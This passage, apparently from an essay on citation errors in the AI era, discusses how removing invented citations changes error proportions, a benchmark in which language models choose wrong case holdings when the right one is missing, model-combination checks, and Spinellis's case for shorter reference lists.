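Some of this apparent shift is only a change in proportions. Suppose a draft has 100 citations, of which four are invented and six are real but don't support the claim. If the author deletes the four invented ones, unsupported citations rise from 60% to 100% of the errors, although their number hasn't changed. If the author instead replaces the four with real papers they haven't read, and half of those don't support the claim, the draft has eight errors, down from ten, but all eight are hard to find. Readers who trust the references more because they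 all exist could then be worse off.

Substitutions like this happen. Deloitte apparently replaced an invented article with a real one on a different subject after someone had exposed the fakes, when it had a reason to defend its report. An author who gets a warning from a journal's software may feel the same pressure to defend a paper.

AI tools can make the same mistake. *Commit or Abstain?* tested ten models on excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt had the description of a cited case's holding removed, and the models had to choose the right description from a list. For 1,670 of the 5,314 excerpts, the list did not include the right description, so the correct answer was "none of these".

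The six models that generate text still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those cases. The other four were "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The most cautious of these chose a wrong holding in 30% of cases, but it also answered "none" in 26% of cases where the right holding was on the list. Most of the models were cheap, so leading models may do better. The result suggests that a tool restricted to real cases will often offer the closest one, even if that case doesn't fit.

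Evidence that errors have shifted over time is much weaker. About 42% of the matters in Charlotin's database involve a real authority cited for something it does not support, but that figure doesn't show whether the share has risen since lawyers began using checkers. Any rise could also reflect courts getting better at spotting such errors. To measure a shift, a researcher would have to read the sources cited in random samples of documents from before and after a court or journal introduced existence checks.

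Combining models may reduce unsupported citations. In the same test, using a decision model to check the best text-generating model's answers halved the wrong citations. An answer was accepted only when both models agreed, and a person reviewed the rest.

Spinellis wants reviewers to expect fewer references, each tied to a specific claim, and points out that Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity has none. He argues that long reference lists used to show that an author knew the literature, but that AI can now produce them with almost no effort. Shorter lists would also make it more realistic to read the sources. At ten minutes per reference, checking whether 39 references support the claims they are cited for takes six and a half hours, while checking ten takes less than two.
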